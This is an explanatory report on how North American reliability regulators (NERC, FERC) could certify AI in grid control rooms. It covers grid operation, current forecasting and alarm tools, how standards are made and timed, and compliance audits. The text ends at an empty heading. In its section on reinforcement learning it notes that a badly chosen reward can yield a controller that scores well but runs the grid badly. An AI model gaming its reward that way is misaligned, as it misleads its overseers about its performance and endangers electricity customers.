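# How electricity reliability regulators could certify AI in grid operations

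## How a power grid is operated and who regulates its reliability

A power grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that carries electricity from generators to customers. The United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico share four large grids, called the Eastern, Western, Quebec and Texas interconnections. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit company, writes mandatory standards for the reliability and security of the high-voltage part of these grids. In the United States, a standard takes effect only after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it. The standards apply to the bulk electric system (BES), which broadly means the transmission lines, larger power plants and control centres at 100 kilovolts and above.

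Grid companies now use AI for forecasting and paperwork, and researchers are building tools that would be more directly involved in controlling the grid. NERC and FERC already hold companies to rules on relays, operator training and cybersecurity. Whether they could certify AI in a similar way depends a good deal on which decisions the AI is used for, because some take hundredths of a second and others take half an hour.

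### Why supply has to match demand

The *Reliability Primer* (2024) by FERC staff explains that storing electricity in large quantities is still expensive. Production therefore has to match consumption from moment to moment, and the grid's frequency shows how closely it does. North American grids run on alternating current at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz), and conventional generators spin in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation. The generators slow down, and frequency drops across the whole interconnection. The sudden loss of one large generator in Kentucky can lower the frequency from Miami to Toronto.

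How fast frequency drops is a matter of simple physics. If E is the kinetic energy in the rotating machines and ΔP is the shortfall in power, frequency f starts to change at the rate

df/dt = −f × ΔP / (2E)

If a grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy stored in its rotors lost a 1,000-megawatt plant and nothing responded, its frequency would fall by 0.15 hertz each second, or half a hertz in a little over three seconds. Large frequency deviations can damage turbine blades, and at very low frequencies relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

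The Texas power grid came close to collapse in February 2021. Record cold knocked out power plants. It also pushed demand to 69 gigawatts, compared with a typical winter peak of 57, according to Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). Operators at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had minutes to order utilities to cut off customers.

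### From milliseconds to half an hour

| Layer | Typical time | What acts | Where people come in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection | Hundredths to tenths of a second | Relays and circuit breakers | Engineers choose the settings in advance |
| Automatic control | A fraction of a second to several seconds | Governors, voltage regulators, automatic generation control | Operators watch and can intervene |
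| Dispatch | Typically every five minutes | Optimisation software | Operators check inputs and can override results |
| Operator action | Minutes, with a 30-minute limit after some events | People in a control room | They decide |

Protection deals with faults, which are short circuits caused by things like lightning or falling trees. Sensors measure current and voltage on a line, and a relay compares the readings with its settings. If the readings indicate a fault, the relay trips a circuit breaker, usually within a few cycles of the current (one cycle is a sixtieth of a second). Many relays then reclose the breaker after a preset delay, since most such faults clear themselves. If the fault is still there, the line stays out until a crew fixes it. Backup relays wait slightly longer and disconnect a larger area if the first relay fails. This all happens too fast for anyone to supervise, so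 people can exercise judgement only beforehand, when they choose the settings.

In normal operation, automatic controls keep the system near its targets. A governor on each conventional generator senses the shaft's speed and corrects it by adjusting the flow of steam, water or gas. Governors stop a fall in frequency but don't return it to 60 hertz. A central program called automatic generation control does that. It compares frequency and the power flowing to neighbouring areas with their scheduled values, and sends adjustments to selected plants every few seconds. Most generators also have regulators that control voltage.

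Dispatch is the choice of how much power each plant produces. In regions with organised power markets, a program chooses the plant outputs p₁, p₂, … that minimise total cost c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …, subject to constraints. The outputs must add up to forecast demand plus losses. Each plant must stay within its output limits and can change its output only at a limited rate. No line may carry more than its rating, even after the sudden loss of another line or plant. The program takes the demand forecast as given, so an error in the forecast carries over into the dispatch.

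Operators handle the rest, including most unplanned events. Much of their work follows the N-1 criterion, which requires that the grid be able to lose its most important generator or line at any moment without pushing the remaining equipment past its emergency ratings or stability limits. According to FERC, after a failure operators must return the system to normal limits, and to a condition in which it could survive the next failure, as soon as practical and in no more than 30 minutes.

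### What the control-room software does

Control room operators monitor the grid through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Devices in substations report breaker positions, voltages and power flows every few seconds, and operators send commands back through the same system to open a breaker or adjust a transformer. Newer instruments called phasor measurement units take measurements many times a second.

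Raw readings are not enough to run on. Some are wrong or late, some are missing, and most meters do not measure the phase angles that determine how power flows. A second program, the state estimator, therefore looks for the one set of voltages and angles, x, that best fits all the readings at once. In its standard form it minimises

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is the reading of meter i, hᵢ(x) is what that meter would show if the grid were in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. A reading far from its fitted value is probably bad, and the program can throw it out.

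Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. The program removes one line, transformer or generator from its model, recalculates all the flows and voltages, records any that are outside their limits, then restores the element and moves on to the next. If losing line A would overload line B, the operator has to act while both lines are still working. This is how a control room applies the N-1 criterion, and the results are also used to set the line limits that the dispatch program has to stay within.

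The method is harder to apply when several problems occur at once. During a severe windstorm in 2022, PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, faced 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies and multiple constraints at the same time. It ordered a utility to disconnect customers as a precaution against cascading failures. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues write in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that PJM's tools and procedures suit one contingency and one constraint at a time. Speed is also a limit. ERCOT runs a fuller version of the optimisation that takes so long to compute that staff restrict how many cases they study in real time, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Much of the interest in AI comes from problems like these.

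### Who sets and enforces the rules

The legal basis for US reliability regulation is section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, two years after a blackout that began in Ohio and spread through eastern Canada to New York and New England. Under it, NERC writes the reliability standards. FERC certifies NERC for that role, reviews the standards it proposes, and can direct it to write one on a particular subject. Both can enforce the standards. Six Regional Entities, including Texas RE, do much of the monitoring for NERC. Canadian provinces regulate reliability on their side of the border.

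Section 215 applies to the "users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system, including federal power agencies, municipal utilities and rural cooperatives, most of which FERC does not otherwise regulate. Companies on NERC's compliance registry are called registered entities, and each must follow the standards for its role. A firm that only sells control software to a utility has no such role. This will matter for AI because few utilities build their own models.

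Reliability coordinators have the most authority. Each one monitors a wide area and can order others to act to prevent or limit an emergency. FERC counts 13 of them in the Eastern interconnection, two in the Western and one in Texas. Below them, about 101 balancing authorities keep generation and demand equal within their own metered boundaries, and about 174 transmission operators run local transmission systems. Generator operators run the plants. One company can hold several of these roles. PJM, for example, is the reliability coordinator, balancing authority and transmission operator for its territory, and also runs the power market there.

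States regulate much of the power system. Section 215 excludes local distribution, and FERC explains that its authority also excludes long-term resource planning and the construction of new plants and lines, which typically falls to state or local bodies. State commissions also oversee the utilities that serve homes and businesses. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, and their policies for those uses, within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, a definition that, read literally, covers demand forecasting tools as well as chatbots.

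### What "AI" means in a control room

This broad definition works for an inventory but doesn't help much in deciding how to test a system. The programs described so far, from the relay to the dispatch optimiser, are conventional software. People wrote their rules or equations, and an engineer with the specification can work out what each program should do with a given input. Machine learning systems, by contrast, "learn from data rather than follow hard coded instructions", as Texas RE (2026) told an audience of companies it oversees.

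The simplest case is a model trained for one task. To build a demand forecaster, an engineer collects years of weather and consumption data and runs a fitting procedure that adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match the record. The finished model takes in tomorrow's weather and outputs a demand forecast. Such outputs are hard to explain because nobody wrote down a rule for what the answer should be. Walter and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the lack of discrete code that produces the outputs deterministically, but many trained models return exactly the same answer every time for the same input.

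Reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions. The model tries actions, in practice mostly in a simulator, and training makes it favor those that score higher on a reward the designers defined. ERCOT lists frequency and voltage control, power plant scheduling and restoration after a blackout among the possible applications. A mistake in these uses is a wrong action, not just a wrong number, and a badly chosen reward can produce a controller that scores well but runs the grid badly.

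Language models learn from very large amounts of text and generate text in reply to requests. The same model can summarise alarms, search a manual or write code, so there is no single task to test it on. ERCOT's review finds that language models' weaknesses include a shortage of power-engineering training data, a lack of adaptation to physical principles and probabilistic output. It concludes that they are promising as supporting tools under expert oversight. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can also use software tools. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, showed one called Raphson in a March 2026 webinar. An engineer sets an objective and approves a scope of work, and a group of agents then sets up and runs simulations and writes the report. In the EPRI (2026) design, a protection agent runs short-circuit studies, checks whether relays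 coordinate with one another and updates their settings in study software, not on live relays.

### What grid operators use now

Most of the AI that grid operators have described in 2025 and 2026 consists of models trained for a single task, and its main use is forecasting. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* places neural networks for short-term demand forecasting among the earliest applications of machine learning in power systems.

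ERCOT has gone into the most detail. It runs one tool that predicts how much charge the batteries on its system hold and another that predicts the consumption of large flexible loads. Each forecasts two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast is the average of seven models, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Staff see the results in an internal analysis tool. ERCOT was also developing a model to spot abnormal market prices, most of which come from faulty input data to the dispatch program. Under the existing rule-based checks, some of these errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. Conventional software can therefore produce wrong results even when people can check the program, because its input data may be wrong. The same August 2025 review lists reinforcement learning and language models only as possible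 future uses.

PJM's best-documented AI deployment is outside the control room. HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, helps staff review applications to connect new power plants, for instance by checking proof that the developer controls the site. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan, sees a major role for AI in forecasting, outage planning and operator training, but adds that PJM is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". ERCOT is also working on connection planning, with MIT researchers, according to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026). The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), PJM's neighbour to the west, has announced that it will use Microsoft's AI technology to plan its system and operate its markets, according to a January 2026 listing in RTO Insider's *artificial intelligence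 (AI)* coverage. That would bring AI closer to dispatch, though the announcement alone is little evidence of what the software will be allowed to decide.

Language models have come closest to use by grid operators in handling alarms. Even ordinary weather can set off many alarms at once, and sorting them takes operators' attention away from other work. EPRI's demonstration application lets operators ask questions about alarms in plain English, and in 2026 EPRI added basic suggested actions. EPRI says that guardrails in the design "eliminate hallucinations" (fluent but false statements), but the webinar slides give no error rates to support this strong claim. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a federal energy laboratory, has its own alarm tool, which runs an AI model on local computers (Choi, *Control Room of the Future*, 2026). The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding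 more AI tools to support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026).

None of these accounts from ERCOT, PJM or EPRI describes a language model or a reinforcement-learning system that sends commands to grid equipment. The consultancy Verdantix similarly concludes in its *Market Insight* on grid operations that, across the industry, AI adoption is speeding up in forecasting and planning but remains limited in autonomous real-time control.

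The uses of AI were broadly similar a few years earlier. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a study by CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, drew on a survey from late 2022 and early 2023. The survey had 109 participants, including 58 system operators, in 26 countries. CIGRE's working group selected five uses for their maturity and the sector's interest: forecasting renewable energy, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, managing alarms, inspecting equipment visually and managing congested lines. Alarm management tools have since begun to use language models.

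PJM's experience up to 2024 suggests that projects were often held back by problems other than accuracy. In testing, one model forecast some power exchanges with neighbouring grids exceptionally well, but PJM dropped it for lack of dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it. Another method, developed in response to the 2022 storm, optimised how much load to shed and used machine learning to suggest which circuits to cut off. It passed its tests, but PJM staff suggested in an internal discussion that an operator would still have to verify each plan before it was issued.

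Wilden reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) that by October 2026 utilities were using AI to forecast demand and prioritize equipment maintenance, but inconsistent or unauditable outputs were limiting wider use. One expert told her that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what actions it had taken and why. This is a serious problem for a company that has to prove its compliance to an auditor.

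## How mandatory grid standards are made and how long they take

Before 2005, reliability rules in the United States were voluntary. NERC, which utilities founded in 1968 after an earlier blackout in the Northeast, published operating policies but had no power to penalise companies that ignored them. The blackout of August 14, 2003 persuaded Congress to make the rules mandatory. It interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand and cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. In parts of the United States, the power was out for up to four days.

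### The 2003 blackout

The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in its final report, published in April 2004, that much of the trouble began in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. At 2:14 p.m. FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped working. Nothing on the screens showed this, so the operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was fine. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three 345-kilovolt lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Other companies phoned to report odd readings, but the operators didn't grasp how serious the problem was in time to act. At 4:06 a relay disconnected another major line because it registered heavy current and low voltage as a fault. The outage then spread through the Northeast in about seven minutes.

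Staff at MISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, might have noticed the danger earlier if their state estimator had been working. It was out of use for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst who had corrected its input data forgot to switch its automatic runs back on.

GE Energy, which supplied the alarm program, later traced the failure to a race condition, a bug that appears only when two parts of a program use the same data at the wrong moment. The company said the program had run for more than three million hours at customers' sites without the bug appearing. A long record of trouble-free use is therefore weak evidence that either conventional software or AI is free of rare failures.

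The inquiry also found that FirstEnergy and MISO had broken several of NERC's voluntary policies. The first of its 46 recommendations was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for violations.

### What the 2005 law lets FERC do

Congress followed this advice in August 2005 with section 215, which had a separate organisation, rather than FERC, draft the standards. FERC set out criteria for that organisation and its standards in Order 672 of February 2006, and certified NERC that July. In Order 693 of March 2007, it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted and postponed deciding on the other 24. FERC considered many of the approved standards flawed and told NERC to improve 56 of them, but all 83 still became mandatory on June 18, 2007, almost four years after the blackout.

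FERC can approve a proposed standard if it finds the text "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". If it disapproves, it must remand the standard (send it back to NERC for more work). FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard, and can set a deadline when it does. It relied on this power in its 2026 order about data centres, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*. The compliance consultant Shockley points out in *Rebuilding the Runway While the Planes Are Still Landing* that FERC gives due weight to NERC's technical expertise when it reviews a standard, except on the standard's effect on competition.

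FERC can't write or edit a standard itself. If NERC proposes a test every five years and FERC thinks it should be every year, FERC has to either remand the standard or approve it and order NERC to submit a stronger version. FERC usually approves and orders changes, since a remand can leave the grid with no rule in the meantime. FERC could therefore order NERC to write a standard on AI in control rooms, but NERC would have to draft the wording of any test or limit.

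### From a request to an enforceable rule

NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper by a task force on reforming the standards process, describes the steps from an idea for a standard to FERC's review. Anyone can submit a request. A request for a new standard should include a technical justification that covers costs and benefits. The Standards Committee, an elected body that represents the different parts of the industry, can accept, reject, return or delay the request. NERC posts accepted requests for 30 days of public comment.

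The committee then appoints a drafting team, made up mostly of volunteers from companies that will have to comply with the standard. The team answers the comments on the request and, once the committee agrees, writes the standard and an implementation plan. The plan sets how long companies have to prepare after FERC approves the standard.

NERC opens the draft for comment for at least 45 days. During the first 30 days, members of its Registered Ballot Body can sign up to vote on that standard, and those who sign up vote in the last ten days. The Ballot Body has ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, grid operators, electricity users and government bodies. A company can vote once in each segment for which it qualifies.

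A valid ballot needs a response from at least 75% of those who signed up. The standard passes if the average level of support across segments is at least two-thirds. When every voting segment has ten or more voters, the calculation is

A = (1/S) × Σ yₛ / (yₛ + nₛ)

where S is the number of segments voting, yₛ is the number of yes votes in segment s and nₛ is the number of no votes that came with comments. Abstentions and unexplained no votes drop out. In a segment with fewer than ten voters, each voter carries a tenth of a segment's weight.

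This weighting stops the most common type of company from outvoting all the others, but it can also defeat a draft that most voters support. Suppose two segments of 100 companies each vote 90% in favour, and two segments of ten each vote 40% in favour. The draft has the support of 188 of the 220 voters, or 85%, but it fails because its weighted score is only 65%.

After a failed ballot, the team usually revises the draft and posts it for another round of comments and voting, with no fixed limit on the number of rounds. Once a draft has passed and the team plans no more substantive changes, voters get a final ballot in which they can change their votes. The team can skip this step if support reached 85%. The draft then goes to NERC's board, and if the board adopts it, NERC files it with FERC and the Canadian authorities.

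A standard that passed on its first ballot would spend only 75 days in the required comment periods. Real projects take much longer because of drafting and repeated ballots, a cycle the task force calls "Lather, Rinse, Repeat". The companies voting on a draft will have to prove that they comply with it, and NERC blames compliance worries for repeated failed ballots.

### Cybersecurity rules from 2003 to 2026

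NERC adopted its first cybersecurity standard in August 2003, coincidentally the same month as the blackout. Urgent Action Standard 1200 was temporary, and companies that broke it faced no fines. NERC later replaced it with eight permanent standards, the first CIP standards, which FERC approved in Order 706 in January 2008.

FERC ordered NERC to remove provisions that told companies to use "reasonable business judgment" and let them accept certain risks instead of dealing with them. The standards also gave companies wide freedom to decide which of their assets were critical, and therefore what the rules covered. In April 2009 Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry that only 31% of the companies answering a survey had identified at least one critical asset.

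Version 5 of the CIP standards largely ended this freedom. It introduced the BES Cyber System as the basic unit of regulation and set fixed criteria for ranking these systems by the harm they could cause. FERC approved it in November 2013, and most of it took effect in July 2016, more than eight years after Order 706.

FERC then ordered standards on two new subjects. In July 2016 it told NERC to address the security of products and services that utilities buy from suppliers. The resulting supply chain standards took effect in October 2020. In January 2023 FERC ordered a standard on monitoring traffic inside a utility's protected networks, which could reveal an attacker who had got past the outer defences. It approved that standard, CIP-015-1, in June 2025, but told NERC to extend it to more systems. The extended version was up for adoption in mid-2026, according to NERC board papers (2026).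 The first compliance deadline for the original version is October 2028.

FERC published two more final rules on CIP standards in March 2026. One approves stronger protections for lower-impact systems, and the other adapts the standards to virtualisation, in which several virtual computers share one physical machine. FERC (2026) credits the latter change with "significant cyber security benefits". NERC had started work on the virtualisation changes in 2016 and filed the revised standards in July 2024.

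Virtualisation is probably the closest precedent for AI in the history of the CIP standards. NERC had written the old text on the assumption that a system was a physical device, and it had to rework its definitions for software that could move from one machine to another. The project took ten years, even though virtual machines were already common in corporate computing when it began.

### Solar and battery inverters, 2016 to 2026

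Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an electronic device called an inverter turns into alternating current for the grid. An inverter's response to a fault depends mostly on its control software, while a conventional generator's response depends heavily on the physics of its spinning rotor.

This became a serious problem on August 16, 2016, when the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a series of faults on high-voltage lines. After one of them, the grid lost about 1,200 megawatts of solar generation, even though the protection had cleared the fault normally within a few cycles. NERC and its western Regional Entity found that about 700 megawatts had shut down because inverters miscalculated the grid's frequency. Their software calculated frequency from the voltage waveform, which the fault had briefly distorted, and got a result below 57 hertz. The inverters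 were set to disconnect immediately at that level, but the true frequency never fell below 59.8 hertz. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that stopped supplying current when the voltage dipped.

Grid planners hadn't expected this because, in their simulations, plants stayed connected through faults that would have disconnected them in reality. Inverter manufacturers usually keep their control code secret, so planners rely on models that manufacturers and plant owners provide. Some are generic models with adjustable parameters, and others are compiled files that planners can run but can't read. The generic models often left out the functions that actually tripped the plants. Owners also submitted default values, or changed the settings on site without updating the model.

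Manufacturers soon fixed the frequency calculation by adding a short delay, and NERC issued alerts and guidance. But inverters kept failing in other ways, including in two large disturbances near Odessa, Texas, in 2021 and 2022. FERC ordered mandatory standards in October 2023, in Order 901. According to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), Order 901 cited 12 NERC reports on how inverters behaved during disturbances. FERC asked for three batches of rules, covering data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance.

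The first batch included a standard requiring inverters to stay connected through brief disturbances. The normal process failed to produce an agreed text, so in 2024 NERC's board finished the standard by using, for the first time, a special authority that was more than a decade old. FERC approved the standard in July 2025. NERC filed the second batch, five standards on models and data, in November 2025, and FERC approved them in February 2026. The last batch was still going through ballots in August 2026, according to Texas RE, and a related project on more detailed simulation models was on hold.

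The February 2026 standards deal with secret software through verification, which checks a model's structure and settings against the equipment's documentation, and validation, which compares the model's predictions with measurements. Planners must compare their system models with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months. Order 901 also called for plant owners to install equipment that records disturbances. For plants too small for NERC's registry, it made the transmission owner or distribution company responsible for providing models. None of this requires manufacturers to reveal their code. Regulators can therefore set rules for software they can't read, as long as they can require someone to measure what it does. This approach would also work for some trained models, though a comparison with past measurements is weak evidence about a model that has since been retrained.

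Nine and a half years passed between the fire and the modelling standards. The first seven passed before FERC ordered NERC to act, and FERC's final review took less than four months.

### Large computing loads, 2024 to 2026

NERC has moved much faster on data centres and cryptocurrency mines, which it calls computational loads. The risk they pose to the grid became obvious in July 2024, when a line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, and a sudden loss of demand raises frequency and voltage.

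NERC started with guidance, posting a draft guideline in November 2025 that drew more than 800 comments. A technical conference followed in February 2026, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). The Standards Committee authorised a request for a mandatory standard on March 18, and two days later NERC told FERC that it aimed to file one by the end of the year. In May NERC issued an alert as a stopgap. Companies on its registry had to acknowledge the alert within days and report on their progress by August 3, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The alert went to utilities because the data centres were not on the registry.

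On July 16, FERC turned NERC's target into a legal deadline of December 31, 2026, saying it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026), by the lawyers Wilson, Li and Grostefon, explains that the order itself set no requirements for data centres. By mid-October the standards had passed their final ballot, according to Patel's *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026). Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November.

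That is eight months from an authorised request to a filing. FERC's order can't explain all of this speed, since NERC already had early drafts when FERC issued it. Reusing existing text also helped. In NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Load* (2026), a presentation from early July, the drafters say they are reusing "time-tested, compliance-vetted" language from comparable standards and adding new wording only where data centres differ. The first phase is also fairly narrow. The drafts NERC (2026) put out for comment cover connection studies, modelling data, communications, protection and disturbance recording. NERC has left further requirements for a second phase in 2027.

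Drafters of a standard on AI in grid control would have less existing text to copy. To make data centres share operating data with their transmission operators, drafters can copy a rule that already applies to power plants, but NERC has no rule on how to test a reinforcement-learning controller. The computing-load project is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one, and a comparison with other standards that FERC has ordered suggests the same.

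| Subject | FERC orders a standard | NERC files it | FERC approves it | Months from order to approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical security of substations | March 2014 | May 2014 | November 2014 | 8 |
| Supply chain security | July 2016 | September 2017 | October 2018 | 27 |
| Monitoring inside networks | January 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 | 29 |
| Inverter models and data | October 2023 | November 2025 | February 2026 | 28 |
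| Computing loads | July 2026 | November 2026 | Pending | |

The physical security standard was quick because FERC gave NERC only 90 days, after gunmen badly damaged a California substation. The three other approved standards took between 27 and 29 months. At that pace, if FERC ordered an AI standard in January 2027, FERC would approve the text in the second quarter of 2029. Companies would then probably have two or three years to comply. Many of the models in use at the time of the order would be obsolete by then, so a standard that named particular techniques would become outdated.

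### Does industry voting slow or weaken the rules?

The companies that have to follow NERC's standards help write them and then vote on them, which raises the worry that they will delay or weaken strict rules. Section 215 requires notice, public comment, due process, openness and a balance of interests, but it doesn't require that these companies draft the standards or vote on them. In Order 672, FERC accepted the American National Standards Institute's consensus process as one reasonable way to meet the requirements, but was concerned about how long it might take.

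Decent evidence supports the charge that the process is slow. NERC reports that its board used its special authority twice in 2024, for the inverter standard and for one on power plants in cold weather, because the normal process had not produced consensus on matters FERC had ordered NERC to address. The task force also found that some people vote no because they haven't read the draft. Membership of the Ballot Body fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and the two segments for electricity users are chronically short of members. Some respondents to the task force's survey complained that large utilities can dominate by voting in several segments.

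Voting doesn't explain most of the delay on inverters, since seven years passed before FERC ordered a standard. The computing-load standards got through their ballots in a few months.

The best evidence that industry involvement weakens rules comes from the first CIP standards, with their appeal to business judgment. The computing-load project is a more ambiguous example. In April 2026 NERC proposed to register loads of 20 megawatts or more connected at 60 kilovolts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). By October the thresholds were 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts, as Walton reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). The April proposal could have covered a 30-megawatt data centre, but the October thresholds would exclude it. NERC may have given in to pressure,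 or it may have sensibly concentrated on the facilities that pose the most risk. Either way, the change came through public comments on the registration rules, which NERC (2026) revised in August, and not through a ballot, so abolishing the vote wouldn't remove this kind of influence.

NERC replies that engineers who run the grid catch mistakes before a rule becomes binding, and that early agreement saves time later. It says regulators tend to approve its standards faster than other regulations, and that few standards face a challenge after filing. FERC's quick approval of the inverter modelling standards fits this account. Many survey respondents wanted to keep the two-thirds threshold as a guard against poorly supported standards, although participants in a process may be more likely than outsiders to defend it.

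The history of the inverter ride-through standard may also support NERC's case. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary* (2026) records that a revised version passed with 88% support in July 2026, a year after FERC approved the original. The council voted against the revision. The quick revision could mean that the original had problems because NERC finished it in a hurry, but NERC also revises many standards that passed in the usual way.

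The argument from expertise is weaker for AI. Utility engineers know best how relays and control rooms work in practice, but few of them build trained models, and PJM has already had to drop a promising model because it lacked the staff to evaluate it. Much of the relevant knowledge is in software companies and research labs. They can comment on a draft, but none of the ten voting segments is meant for software suppliers. A drafting team for an AI standard would need to recruit experts from these organizations and watch for their commercial interests.

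### NERC's reform of the process

NERC has tried to speed up standards development before. Changes in 2023 shortened some comment periods, ended the requirement to keep the American National Standards Institute's accreditation, and let the board order the development of a standard on its own initiative. NERC staff found only modest time savings. One change was meant to give requests that NERC's technical committee had already endorsed a shorter, informal comment procedure, but more of them went through the longer, formal procedure after the change.

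In February 2025 the board set up the task force to propose more radical changes. The task force's options that July included replacing the ballot with notice and comment, the method FERC uses for its own rules. Another was a standing body in which two representatives from each of 11 sectors would vote on behalf of everyone else. The board accepted the final recommendations in February 2026, according to Mitchell's *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*, an article from one of the six Regional Entities.

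The final plan keeps the vote but gives it a smaller role, as Shockley describes. Twice a year, anyone can propose a standard. A new subcommittee then ranks the proposals and writes a short outline for each project that goes ahead. FERC's orders and urgent requests from the board go on a faster track. NERC staff write the first full draft with help from AI tools, and a person must check the tools' output. A pool of more than 75 experts then refines the draft. After one or two comment periods, the Ballot Body members who took part in them vote once, over 30 days. Approval still requires two-thirds. If the ballot fails, NERC can hold at most one more.

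The target is 12 to 18 months from the start of a project to adoption. FERC's review and the time companies get to prepare would add to that. The target looks optimistic for a subject as unfamiliar as AI, but even 18 months would be faster than the 25 months NERC took to file the inverter modelling standards after Order 901.

Shockley supports the reform but worries about how first drafts will be written. Volunteer teams were slow, but their drafts included the experience of working operators from the start. If NERC's staff alone choose an AI tool's instructions and reference material, he argues, their view of the subject will shape every standard before an outside expert reads it. Reviewers are better at correcting a draft than at noticing what it omits. His concern is reasonable, though volunteers also miss things, and the first CIP standards had large gaps even though they were written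 without AI.

None of this is in force yet. NERC put the necessary rule changes out for comment on August 26, 2026, and scheduled a ballot for October 16 to 26, according to Texas RE. Changes to the manual that governs standards need two-thirds support from the existing Ballot Body, then approval from NERC's board and FERC. Shockley expects the transition to run through 2027, so a request made now for an AI standard could begin under the old process and finish under the new one.

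## How compliance is audited and penalised

A company that breaks a reliability standard often finds the breach itself, reports it, fixes it and pays no fine. NERC and the six Regional Entities audit companies and can impose large fines. But years can pass between audits, and auditors check only a sample of the records, so the system relies heavily on companies to find and report their own breaches.

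### From registration to an audit

A company must first register with NERC for each of its roles, such as generator owner or transmission operator. NERC counted 347 registration changes in 2024, of which 218 were activations, according to McMillan's *NERC Annual Compliance Report Highlights*. Most involved companies that own or operate power plants.

The Regional Entity then assesses the company's inherent risk, meaning the harm it could do to the grid given its size, location, equipment and roles. It also considers the company's compliance history and internal controls, which are its own checks for preventing or catching mistakes. Every year NERC and the Regional Entities publish a list of priority risks, and the Regional Entity works out which are relevant to each company. Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP Update* describes a recent addition to the list: poor use of operating instructions, the orders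 operators give one another to change the state of the grid.

NERC's rules require reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators to be audited at least every three years. The Regional Entity sets the interval for everyone else according to risk, and a small power plant may go six years or longer without an audit. Between audits, the Regional Entity can make spot checks or ask a company to certify its own compliance.

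Most companies fall into the group without a fixed interval. The *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) from WECC, the Regional Entity for the western grid, listed 480 registered entities in WECC's US territory in February 2026. Of these, 365 owned generators. There were only two reliability coordinators, 34 balancing authorities and 51 transmission operators, so fewer than one in five companies had a role that guarantees an audit every three years. Focusing on the companies with those roles is a sensible use of auditors' time because they run the grid's main control rooms, but an AI controller at a solar plant could run for years before an auditor looked at it.

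### What auditors ask for

The company gets about three months' notice of an audit. The notice lists the requirements the auditors will check and the monitoring period, which Texas RE's *From the Desk of the CEO* (2026) defines as the window over which the auditors assess compliance. This period often goes back to the previous audit. The company must produce evidence that it complied throughout, such as procedures, dated logs, test results, training records and copies of device settings. If a technician tested a relay but nobody kept the record, the company will have trouble proving the test took place.

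Auditors can't read everything, so for many requirements they ask for a full list of the relevant items (the population) and choose a sample from it. The *CMEP May 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, the Regional Entity for much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, describes standard templates for these requests.

A sample is good at finding widespread failures and poor at finding rare ones. If a share p of the items is faulty, a random sample of n items misses every fault with a probability of about

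(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a utility has 1,000 relays and has failed to test 100 of them on time. An auditor who draws 30 at random will miss all the late ones only about 4% of the time. If only 20 are late, the auditor will miss them all more than half the time. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing the relays that look most likely to be late, but then the sample is weaker evidence about the rest.

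Besides reviewing documents, auditors interview the people who do the work, watch them do it and inspect equipment on site.

A company that discovers a breach can report it without waiting for the next audit. It explains the cause, corrects the problem and takes steps to prevent a repeat, often under a formal mitigation plan with deadlines. The Regional Entity then checks that the company has finished the work. NERC sees a high rate of self-reporting as a sign of good internal checks and a healthy culture, according to the annual report that McMillan quotes.

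### How a breach becomes a penalty

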